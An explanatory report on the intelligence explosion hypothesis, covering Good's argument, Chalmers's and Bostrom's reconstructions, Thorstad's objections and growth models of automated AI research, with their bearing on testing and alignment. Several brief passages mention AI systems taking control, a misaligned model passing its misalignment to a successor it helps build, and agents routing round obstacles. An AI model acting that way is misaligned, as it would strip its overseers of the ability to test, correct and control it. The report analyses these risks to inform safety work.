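# The intelligence explosion hypothesis and what it means for safety testing and alignment

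## What an intelligence explosion is

The intelligence explosion hypothesis holds that AI systems able to do AI research would help build better systems, which would do the research better still, and that this loop could compress years of progress into months or less. The name comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one such task, so the machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Human intelligence would fall far behind, and people would never need to invent anything again.

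Good attached the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vernor Vinge included this condition when he quoted the passage in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Critics have disputed Good's word "unquestionably" ever since.

The idea predates the term "intelligence explosion". *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline by Luke Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2012), traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in lectures in 1949 that machines above a critical level of complexity could build machines more complex than themselves, and that the process could then become "explosive". Turing gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester. He thought machines that could think would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and he expected them to take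 control at some stage. Good was already writing of an "explosion" in 1959, and added that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) turned the idea into a forecast with dated milestones, one of which was a machine that could usefully work on improving itself. Earlier programs had fallen short of this. The General Problem Solver, by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, never improved its own methods. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko did well in several fields but could not devise good rules of thumb for itself. Solomonoff instead described a feedback loop in which artificial computer scientists would make hardware cheaper, so people could afford to run more of them.

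Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement" through his writings. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used it to define a "seed AI", a single program designed to understand and rewrite itself, and expected such a program to become superintelligent very quickly. Researchers in 2026 instead discuss a self-improvement loop that involves a whole company, in which each generation of models helps the staff build the next.

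### How developers make a model and improve it

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the parameters. In the first stage, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text. The network predicts each next word fragment, and a procedure nudges every parameter in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

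Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Models now generate some of the training data themselves, by producing solutions and learning from those that pass a check. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) surveys these methods along with work on the harness, the software around a model that supplies memory, tools and a workflow. A better harness can make the system more capable without changing the model's parameters.

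AI progress comes from better algorithms, better data and more computing power, or compute. Developers use training compute to make a model, experiment compute to test ideas, many of which fail, and inference compute to run finished models. Inference compute matters more once AI does research, because it sets how many artificial researchers a company can run at once.

A model can reach a given level of capability through better algorithms or more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach that level. It measures progress by the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

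People produce those gains, and they do most of the work on computers. For example, a researcher might suspect that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. The researcher writes the code, trains one small model on the old mix and another on the new, fixes the bug that crashed the second run, and compares the scores. The researcher then judges whether the gain is real and whether it will hold in a model a hundred times larger. Colleagues build practice tasks and automatic graders for reinforcement learning, speed up the code that spreads a training run over thousands of chips, or test finished models for weaknesses. Somebody also decides which proposed experiments get the limited chips. Automating AI research means handing this whole cycle to AI systems, including the choice of what to try.

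### Five notions that writers run together

Much confusion in the debate comes from using one name for several things. Cunningham and colleagues complain that "recursive self-improvement" can mean any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which covers almost everything since the first tools, or only a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Here the term means a process in which AI systems help to produce better AI systems, which then help more. The process may be partial or complete, and it need not accelerate. Five narrower notions allow finer distinctions.

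| Notion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system produces today becomes an input to the system tomorrow |
| AI able to do the research | AI can, on its own, make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress keeps speeding up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing |
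| Intelligence explosion | AI drives an acceleration so strong that years of advances take months or less |
| Finite-time singularity | In an equation, capability goes to infinity at a definite date |

The table's entries for the feedback loop, AI able to do the research, and self-sustaining acceleration follow the definitions of Cunningham and colleagues, who reserve "intelligence explosion" for the infinite case. From here on, this report uses the wider meaning in the table, which comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The wider meaning suits questions about safety better because a finite but very fast acceleration would already strain testing and oversight, and no real quantity becomes infinite. Solomonoff's equations also went to infinity, and he took this as a sign that they stop being valid near that point.

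None of these notions guarantees the next. A company whose AI could do all the research might still employ people because regulation or habit slows the change. Self-sustaining acceleration can be so gradual that few people would notice it, as when a lab's annual efficiency gain rises from 2.5-fold to 2.6-fold with constant staff and chips. An intelligence explosion can also occur without lasting self-sustaining acceleration, if a single burst after automation produces several years of advances in a few months and then fades.

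The hypothesis also differs from a forecast of rapid economic growth. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the difference with the economist Robin Hanson's model, in which software copies of human brains make the world economy double within months. The copies are no smarter than people, so the model leaves open whether a mind smarter than any human could invent one smarter still.

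### Four hard cases

Engineers have used computers to design faster computers for decades, but this feedback loop has not produced self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues report that steady progress in semiconductors, as in agriculture, has required ever more research effort. Better tools made engineers more productive, but the remaining problems got harder more quickly than the tools improved.

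An AI that improves its own training code by a few per cent is doing recursive self-improvement on a small scale. The result depends on the rounds that follow. If the first round makes training 3 per cent more efficient, the second 1.5 per cent and the third 0.75 per cent, and the gains keep halving, the total gain never gets much beyond 6 per cent. A steady 3 per cent per round, with rounds of equal length, gives ordinary exponential growth. The growth rate increases only if the gains get larger or the rounds get shorter.

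Liu and colleagues distinguish the system being improved from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes and selects the changes, because a better system is not necessarily a better improver. Yampolskiy (2015) made a similar distinction in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reserving the strong sense of recursive self-improvement for software that gets better at improving. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) place virtually all current systems in the weak class by that standard and find that their gains tend to level off. Their evidence comes largely from models and agents that revise their own answers, prompts or code. It applies less directly to an AI company, where engineers and large experiments provide much of the checking that an isolated program lacks.

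AI companies have already reached the stage where AI writes most of their engineers' code, but this falls short of automated research. If writing code takes up half of an engineer's week and AI reduces that time to nothing, the engineer works at most twice as fast. The factor by which AI speeds up human researchers is called the labour uplift. Overall progress speeds up by less, because the engineer still waits for experiments to run on the same number of chips. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated roughly that the feedback loop was strengthening but still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

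Progress in AI can slow down even when AIs do all the research. Imagine a lab with no human staff, a fixed stock of chips and 1,000 AI researchers, who take one year to double algorithmic efficiency. Suppose each doubling also doubles the number of researchers the lab can run on the same chips, so 2,000 work on the second doubling and 4,000 on the third. If each doubling takes four times as much work as the one before, the second takes two years and the third takes four. If each takes only one and a half times as much work, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven.

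Chan and colleagues express the balance as the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if r is below 1 and accelerates if r is above 1. In the example of the slowing laboratory, r is about one half, so full automation is not enough for acceleration. Full automation is also not strictly necessary in the equations of Cunningham and colleagues, because a strong enough loop could speed up progress while a constant number of people still did part of the work.

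### The software route and the hardware route

AI can speed up its own development by improving hardware or software. Hardware improves through better chip designs, more factories and larger data centres, and software through better algorithms, data, code and research methods. A software-driven intelligence explosion would come from software improvements with no growth in hardware.

The two routes differ most in generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes. A new chip design does not help AI research until a factory has made the chips and someone has installed and powered them, a process that Chan and colleagues estimate takes years. A software improvement can help the research almost immediately, because a company only has to load the improved system onto machines it already owns. Some software gains require a new training run, which can take three months or more, but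 that is still much less time than building a chip factory takes.

Yudkowsky illustrates how much this matters with an example from physics, though he warns against treating it as proof by analogy. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron gave rise to 1.0006 neutrons in the next round. The reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for the physicists to watch it and shut it down. It was this slow because a small share of the neutrons emerge with a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication factor, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky compares this faster reaction to an AI that can reinvest its gains without waiting for new chip factories.

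Generation time also affects the speed of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A software loop with modest gains per round could progress faster than a hardware loop with large gains, because its rounds can be shorter.

### Testing, internal use and alignment

Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before its developer releases it to customers or the public. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, which are the levels of ability or acceleration at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards or stop.

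Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, often before or without public release. AI systems that do AI research are deployed this way first, so, as Chan and colleagues point out, much of the research could become automated without outsiders seeing it.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when no one is checking. It matters to the feedback loop because a misaligned system that helps build its successor could make that successor misaligned too.

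## Good's argument, premise by premise

Good's passage comes down to an argument in five steps:

1. People will build a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual task.
2. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
3. People designed the machine itself, so it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same, and so can each machine after it.
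5. Machines will therefore leave human intelligence far behind, in an explosion.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the repetition in step 4 is only implicit in Good's text. Even if we grant the repetition, the conclusion does not follow, because "better" doesn't specify how much better or how soon. If the gains halve each round, or each round takes twice as long as the last, every machine still improves on its designer but progress slows. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink too much and that the rounds not lengthen too much, and Good's passage gives no reason to expect either.

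### Chalmers's reconstruction

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument so that an opponent has to name the part that fails. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, though he thought years might be reasonable.

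Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", which Chalmers defined as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He listed disasters such as nuclear war, shortages of resources, disinclination and active prevention. The definition is deliberately narrow, because if a defeater were anything that stops an intelligence explosion, the conclusion would be close to trivial.

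Chalmers argued that AI will arrive because the brain is a machine that people could eventually simulate. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. The step to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but no improvement in that method turns the children into geniuses, and copying a brain more faithfully doesn't make the copy smarter than the original. Machine learning is different because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Today's models come from machine learning, so this premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2010.

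The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's own, and Chalmers turned it into an induction. If each system, starting with the first AI+, can create a successor that exceeds it by at least as much as the first AI+ exceeded its own creator, enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. The induction depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis needs to hold only until superintelligence is reached. If superintelligence meant 100 times human intelligence, reaching it would take 49 generations if each were 10 per cent better than the last, or seven if each were twice as good.

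Chalmers's direct evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He suggested that a 10 per cent gain in ability would lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation's ability by more than 10 per cent. He also compared Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he answered 26 commentaries and still called the thesis "the key issue".

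Chalmers drew on a separate idea, the speed explosion, for the pace of the steps. If chip speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and AI designers run on the chips they design, then the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. Chalmers noted that physics rules out the infinite series. The idea gives a reason for the steps to get quicker, which Good's passage lacks, but only if faster chips shorten the whole design cycle, including factory work.

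### Effort, difficulty and reinvestment

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, put the size and pace of the steps into one formula in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives it as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Good considered only the effort, which grows as machines get smarter. Bostrom added recalcitrance to the argument. If effort doubles while recalcitrance triples, progress slows down.

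Suppose effort rises in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, a system twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. In Bostrom's explosive case, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so doubling intelligence also halves the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Growth is then four times as fast at twice the intelligence and a hundred times as fast at ten times the intelligence. Because growth is proportional to the square of intelligence, the equation has a finite-time singularity. In Bostrom's worked example, where outside engineers also keep contributing, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

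Yudkowsky treated the problem as one of investment. A system can use its thinking to improve its algorithms, design faster processors or acquire more hardware, and each of these gives it more thinking capacity to reinvest. The outcome depends on the return on that investment, which he compared to the neutron multiplication factor in a nuclear reactor.

A factor below one gives an "intelligence fizzle". Many search problems need exponentially more computing for each further gain in performance, so improvement might grow only as the logarithm of the work done. A million units of work would then produce six units of improvement, and reinvesting those six would add less than 0.000003 more. A factor slightly above one gives an "intelligence combustion", in which AI workers gradually raise the growth rate of the world economy. An explosion needs a factor well above one and a quick return.

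Yudkowsky's case for the explosion starts from human evolution. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, so large gains in cognition did not seem to require exponentially more selection. People have also never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. Yudkowsky called the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and natural selection is weak evidence of how hard engineering is. He made the explosion depend on whether a quantity exceeds a threshold, whereas Good had treated it as certain.

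### Is intelligence one quantity that can be raised?

All these versions treat intelligence as a number. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes the computer scientist Toby Walsh's 2016 objection that growth which looks exponential on one scale can look linear on another. Chalmers had already conceded that for any scale on which his induction works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He therefore restricted the argument to scales that match intuitive judgements of intelligence, but those judgements are a weak guide to systems unlike people.

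His better answer doesn't depend on a notion of intelligence. It requires only an ability that lets systems with more of it create systems with proportionately more of it. Programming might be one. If it is, and people can build a system that programs better than they do, programming ability will explode unless something prevents it. Another ability that people care about, such as doing science or waging war, will explode too if large enough gains in programming always bring some gain in it. That link has to be checked separately for each ability. Chalmers found it more plausible for science than for happiness, and an explosion in programming might improve wisdom only a little.

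Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, separates intelligence from the knowledge a system can already reach and from its control, meaning the actions it has the permission and means to take. Accounts of a fast takeoff often treat both as part of intelligence. A brilliant system achieves little if it lacks either the relevant facts or a way to act, so a sudden rise in intelligence would give power over the world only if knowledge and control came with it.

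### Does general ability make a better AI researcher?

Walsh's main objection was that the hypothesis confuses the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. Yampolskiy (2017) replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* that Chalmers openly assumes the two are linked, through the proportionality thesis. The reply identifies the disputed assumption but doesn't establish whether it is true.

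Thorstad uses Chalmers's own example, Turing, to argue against the thesis. He suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design intelligent systems. Turing's success is therefore evidence of a gift for design, and the gap between his design ability and an average person's may have been enormous. It is also doubtful that the machines Turing designed could design anything.

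Good avoided the difficulty by defining his machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including design. But such a machine is harder to build than one that is brilliant at most things, and real systems are better at some tasks than others. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tackled the research questions of unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2026. The agents did not see the papers, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they did badly at deciding what evidence would settle a question and at abandoning an approach that had failed. This is evidence that the models of mid-2026 were weak at these skills, but it does not show that later models cannot acquire them.

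### Does the growth continue over many steps?

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level. But he gives five reasons to doubt that growth in machine intelligence would keep accelerating until machines were several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

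He begins by arguing that a claim this unusual needs unusually good evidence. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would take twenty. Most proponents therefore assume faster than exponential growth, but rapid growth often ends. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous model from 1960 it would reach infinity by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

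Ord agrees that something would stop any real process before infinity. But if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, growth could follow this kind of curve only briefly and still cover an enormous range of ability. The population example is a good reason to ask for a mechanism that lasts, but AI research works through a different mechanism.

Thorstad's most substantial objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60 per cent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. In semiconductors, research productivity dropped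 eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that artificial researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

The reply is that advances in AI research can enlarge the research workforce itself. A gain in algorithmic efficiency lets a company run more artificial researchers on the same chips, whereas a new drug does not create more chemists. Ord shows that this effect can produce a finite-time singularity even in an economic model where ideas get steadily harder to find. Research can therefore accelerate despite diminishing returns, if they are mild enough. Thorstad is right that even a small decline in returns compounds over many cycles, but so does growth in the workforce, and we cannot tell from evidence on drugs, crops and chips which effect is stronger in AI.

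A single bottleneck can also limit the speed of the whole process. If nine-tenths of a job can go infinitely fast and the last tenth cannot speed up at all, the job gets only ten times faster. Even so, a tenfold speed-up would compress ten years of progress into one. Yudkowsky adds that a capable agent, unlike a pile of uranium, will look for ways round an obstacle. How far it succeeds depends on the obstacle, since slow code is easier to replace than a power station.

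Thorstad's examples of physical constraints come mostly from chip-making. Denser circuits overheat, new factories cost billions, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers had already replied to the general worry about physical limits, arguing that human thinking is unlikely to be near them. The chip examples also apply more to hardware improvements than to software, since better algorithms do not require smaller transistors.

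Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. This result depends partly on the choice of scale. Each extra 400 points in a chess rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Thorstad can fairly answer that proponents of the hypothesis should say which scale they mean.

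Thorstad then uses these doubts against the arguments for an intelligence explosion. He objects that Chalmers's comparison with Turing relies on a single moment early in the history of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. Bostrom gave five reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. Thorstad finds three of them plausible: engineers could refine a brain simulation once the first one works, train systems on more text, or buy better hardware. But he sees no reason why any of these gains should last long enough to produce an explosion. He thinks the other two, a single clever software insight and a sudden shift to general reasoning, only restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

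Bostrom also cited Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, as an example of steady doubling from constant effort. But the effort had grown about eighteen-fold, so recalcitrance had risen. Thorstad points out that with rising recalcitrance, Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

These criticisms succeed against the arguments of 2010 and 2014, which did not rest on measured returns to AI research. In reply, *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) cites evidence from machine learning that strong growth is plausible. It also argues that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for safety.

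The second reply bears on Thorstad's practical conclusion that slower growth would give rival projects time to compete and people time to react, making a single system less likely to take control. His doubts concern growth by orders of magnitude, but several years of AI progress in a few months could fall far short of that and still leave little time to react.

### Would anyone set systems to this work?

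Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation. People might decide against building AI+, governments might forbid it, or AI+ systems might decline to create successors. He doubted prevention could last indefinitely. When he discussed it with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the government would not try to stop the research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build AI+ first.

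Human disinclination now looks weak. Ord reports that leading AI companies increasingly talk about using an AI system to design and build its successor. A legal limit is still possible. It would be a defeater in Chalmers's sense because it would leave the capacity intact but prevent its use.

### Is there a "self" that improves?

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. AI agents run as many copies of one trained model, and every improvement relies on some signal, such as an automatic check that a program gives the right answer. Someone has to provide that signal and change it when it stops being useful. Salvaggio argues that the copies converge on the same tasks if nothing brings in variety, much like the feedback when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker.

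Experiments support part of this. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which models without outside feedback often reasoned worse after revising their own work. They also describe model collapse, in which successive models trained on earlier models' output lose variety. Both findings concern loops with too little outside information.

Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement, like the one used here, does not require a fixed self. It covers an AI that builds an entirely new system, and cases in which people still do almost all the work. The thing that improves is then an organization with models, staff, chips and experiments. Its experiments bring in information that no model already had, so the lack of a fixed self does not stop the loop. Salvaggio's point about signals still matters for speed, because a company that automates everything except the choice of goals and checks can go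 only as fast as the people who make those choices.

### From intelligence to research output

Recent versions of the hypothesis are often about research instead of intelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes AI that drives a century of technological progress in a few years. Some recent mathematical models start with an AI that already does research as well as a human, and track how cheaply it runs. Ord says this is really a "labour explosion", in which the number of workers grows and their quality stays the same.

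The change avoids several objections. Researchers can measure algorithmic efficiency, so they don't have to define intelligence or defend a scale for it. They also don't have to infer research skill from general cleverness, because the models start from an AI that has the skill, and researchers can test whether such an AI exists. Thorstad's puzzle about the 33-million-fold growth in transistors loses its force for the same reason.

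The trade-off is a weaker conclusion. A huge staff of human-level researchers is not a superintelligence, so Good's claim that machines would leave people far behind needs the further premise that this staff could figure out how to build something smarter. Ord treats the labour model as a lower bound, because the artificial researchers could also work on raising their own intelligence.

The new version has its own weak point, the assumption that a copy of an AI is worth as much as another researcher. In the online discussion of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's paper, a critic objected that each human researcher brings new ideas, training and background, while each AI is an identical clone. Kirk-Giannini answered with an imagined engineer called Ava. Copies of Ava could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company hiring more people draws on a limited pool of talent, and later recruits tend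 to be worse. The critic replied that a couple of extra Avas might help, but that a company staffed entirely by them would share all of Ava's blind spots and fall into groupthink. Who is right depends on how different the copies can become, which is the question Salvaggio raised about variety.

The change leaves both diminishing returns and bottlenecks fully in place. Diminishing returns remain because they depend on the problems, not the researchers. Luuk's simulations illustrate one bottleneck. An agent tests ideas one at a time, each test takes a fixed time, and intelligence only improves the choice of what to test. However hard the problem is, an agent that always picks the best idea is then at most ten times as fast as one that picks it one time in ten and otherwise guesses. The agent that always picked the best idea finished in 9.4 units of time in a digital setting and 902 in a physical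 setting, where each test took a hundred times as long.

The model doesn't account for running many tests at once or inventing quicker ones, both of which AI companies can do. Luuk also accepts that the limit is weaker for purely digital work. But AI research still has slow tests, such as large training runs.

Two empirical questions therefore remain. The first is how steeply the returns to AI research diminish compared with the growth in artificial researchers that each improvement makes possible. The second is what else limits the pace of progress once researchers are plentiful, since any number of them can be left waiting for a slow experiment or a human decision.

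## The mathematics of the feedback loop

Once AI does the research, the pace of progress depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. Most recent models of this process adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress across the economy.

### From Jones's equation to a condition

In the version for AI, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, L for the amount of research labour, and the sign ^ for "to the power of":

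increase in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ (delta) is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and measures how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers get 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as much done, and ten times as many get only four times as much done. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

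growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If β were zero, a fixed staff could improve A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^0.4, or 1.32. A fixed staff that took six months to double A would then need almost eight months for the next doubling and more than ten for the one after. To keep a steady pace, the company would have to increase its staff by 59 per cent with every doubling. Jones thought the economy had kept a steady pace in a similar way, because better technology allowed the population to grow exponentially and the extra people kept technology growing exponentially too.

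AI changes where the labour comes from. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the compute that runs the artificial researchers, C, multiplied by how efficiently they use it, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, doubling A now doubles the workforce, which multiplies research output by 1.52 if λ is 0.6, but it also makes further progress 1.32 times as hard. The growth rate therefore rises by 15 per cent. Progress accelerates whenever λ is greater than β, or equivalently, whenever the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are greater than 1. In this example r is 1.5.

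The substitution assumes that a gain in training efficiency lets the same chips run proportionately more researchers. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that quadrupling training efficiency lets a company run only two to four times as many copies, although it also gives the company access to a better model.

Papers use the letter r in two ways. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A in the equation for the yearly increase, 1+λ−β, which is 1.2 in the example. Here r always means λ/β. Under either definition, progress accelerates when r is above 1, because both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. The difference λ−β determines how sharply it accelerates. If λ were 0.06 and β 0.04, λ/β would still be 1.5, but each doubling of A would raise the growth rate by only 1.4 per cent.

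### A worked example

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, and A starts at 1 with a growth rate that would double it every six months if the rate stayed constant. Davidson and Houlden derive that, with only AI labour in the equation, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which here is 0.87 times. The first doubling takes 5.6 months, because growth speeds up during it. The second takes 4.9 months and the third 4.2. Because the doubling times keep shrinking by the same factor, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and A reaches infinity in the equation after about 43 months (3.6 years).

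Swapping the two exponents gives a λ of 0.4, a β of 0.6 and an r of two thirds, and each doubling then takes 15 per cent longer than the last.

| Years | A if r = 1.5 | Current doubling time | A if r = ⅔ | Current doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 months | 1 | 6 months |
| 1 | 5 | 4.3 months | 3.4 | 7.7 months |
| 2 | 57 | 2.7 months | 9 | 9.3 months |
| 3 | 7,400 | 1 month | 21 | 11 months |
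| 3.5 | 44 million | 5 days | 30 | 12 months |

The accelerating and fading cases are hard to tell apart in the first year. In the accelerating case, A grows 100,000-fold in about 3.2 years, by which time the growth rate is ten times its starting value. The growth rate then rises another tenfold in less than four months. In the fading case, A takes 32 years to grow 100,000-fold, and by then each doubling takes five years. Growth in this case keeps slowing but never stops. At a constant pace, with r exactly 1, the same gain would take a little over eight years.

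Small changes to the model can move it from one case to the other. Davidson and Houlden include the compute used for experiments, which stays fixed while the number of artificial researchers grows. They multiply λ by another exponent, α (alpha), for labour's share in producing research. With α at one half, their middle value, r in the first example drops from 1.5 to 0.75, and each doubling takes 7 per cent longer than the last. Their own estimates of r, which allow for fixed compute, range from 0.4 to 3.6, on both sides of the threshold.

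Other feedback loops can have the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition based on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. They multiply the elasticities along each loop from A back to the improvement of A, then add the products. Acceleration sustains itself if the total is above 1. In the first example, the direct effect of existing efficiency on further improvement has an elasticity of 1−β, or 0.6, and AI labour adds λ, also 0.6, for a total of 1.2. They warn that elasticities can change as A grows, so a loop may produce a growth spurt and then weaken.

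*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds loops between different fields of research, and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. An r below 1 in software alone therefore does not rule out acceleration.

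### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In all the equations so far, the speed of improvement is a power of A. With that assumption, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord dropped the assumption and found that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time.

Let f(A) be the speed at which A improves at its current level. A small step up from that level takes a time equal to the size of the step divided by f(A). Adding up these times for every level from the starting point upwards gives the time A needs to reach infinity, which is the integral of 1/f(A). If the integral converges, that time is finite and the equation has a singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to stay above zero, since otherwise A would stop improving.

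His main counterexample is f(A) = A log A. The logarithm of A, which in effect counts how many times A has doubled, then grows exponentially. For example, A might double once in the first six months, twice in the next six, then four times, then eight. That makes 63 doublings in three years, compared with about 13 in the accelerating case in the table. The accelerating case reaches infinity seven months later, while the A log A equation gives a finite value at every date, so a curve without a singularity can be ahead of one with a singularity for years.

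An equation like this might hold if A measured the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of their total number, because they learned a little from each other. But the range of such equations is narrow. Replacing log A with even a tiny positive power of A restores the singularity, and a little duplicated work or difficulty in finding ideas can slow growth to below this range. If this were all, Ord would regard it as little more than an interesting footnote.

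No finite stretch of data can settle whether the blow-up condition holds, because the condition depends on the whole path of f(A). For example, if a capability score grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but continuing the pattern would never produce a singularity. A measured r above 1 is still evidence for continued acceleration, though extrapolating far beyond the data assumes that the equation keeps its form.

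### Why generation time matters

The equations above also assume that each improvement feeds back instantly. In practice, a company has to design an improvement, test it and often train a new model before the gain helps with the next round. Ord therefore replaced continuous growth with separate rounds, each lasting one generation time.

Suppose every round takes three months and adds A² to A. Starting from 2, A goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and passes three million at the end of the first year. After two years it has 105 digits. A always stays finite, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The continuous version of the same equation would reach infinity in about six weeks.

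A singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time, which is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Ord illustrates this with a simplified version of Solomonoff's model, in which successive doublings of computer speed take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. Chalmers's speed explosion gives the same series.

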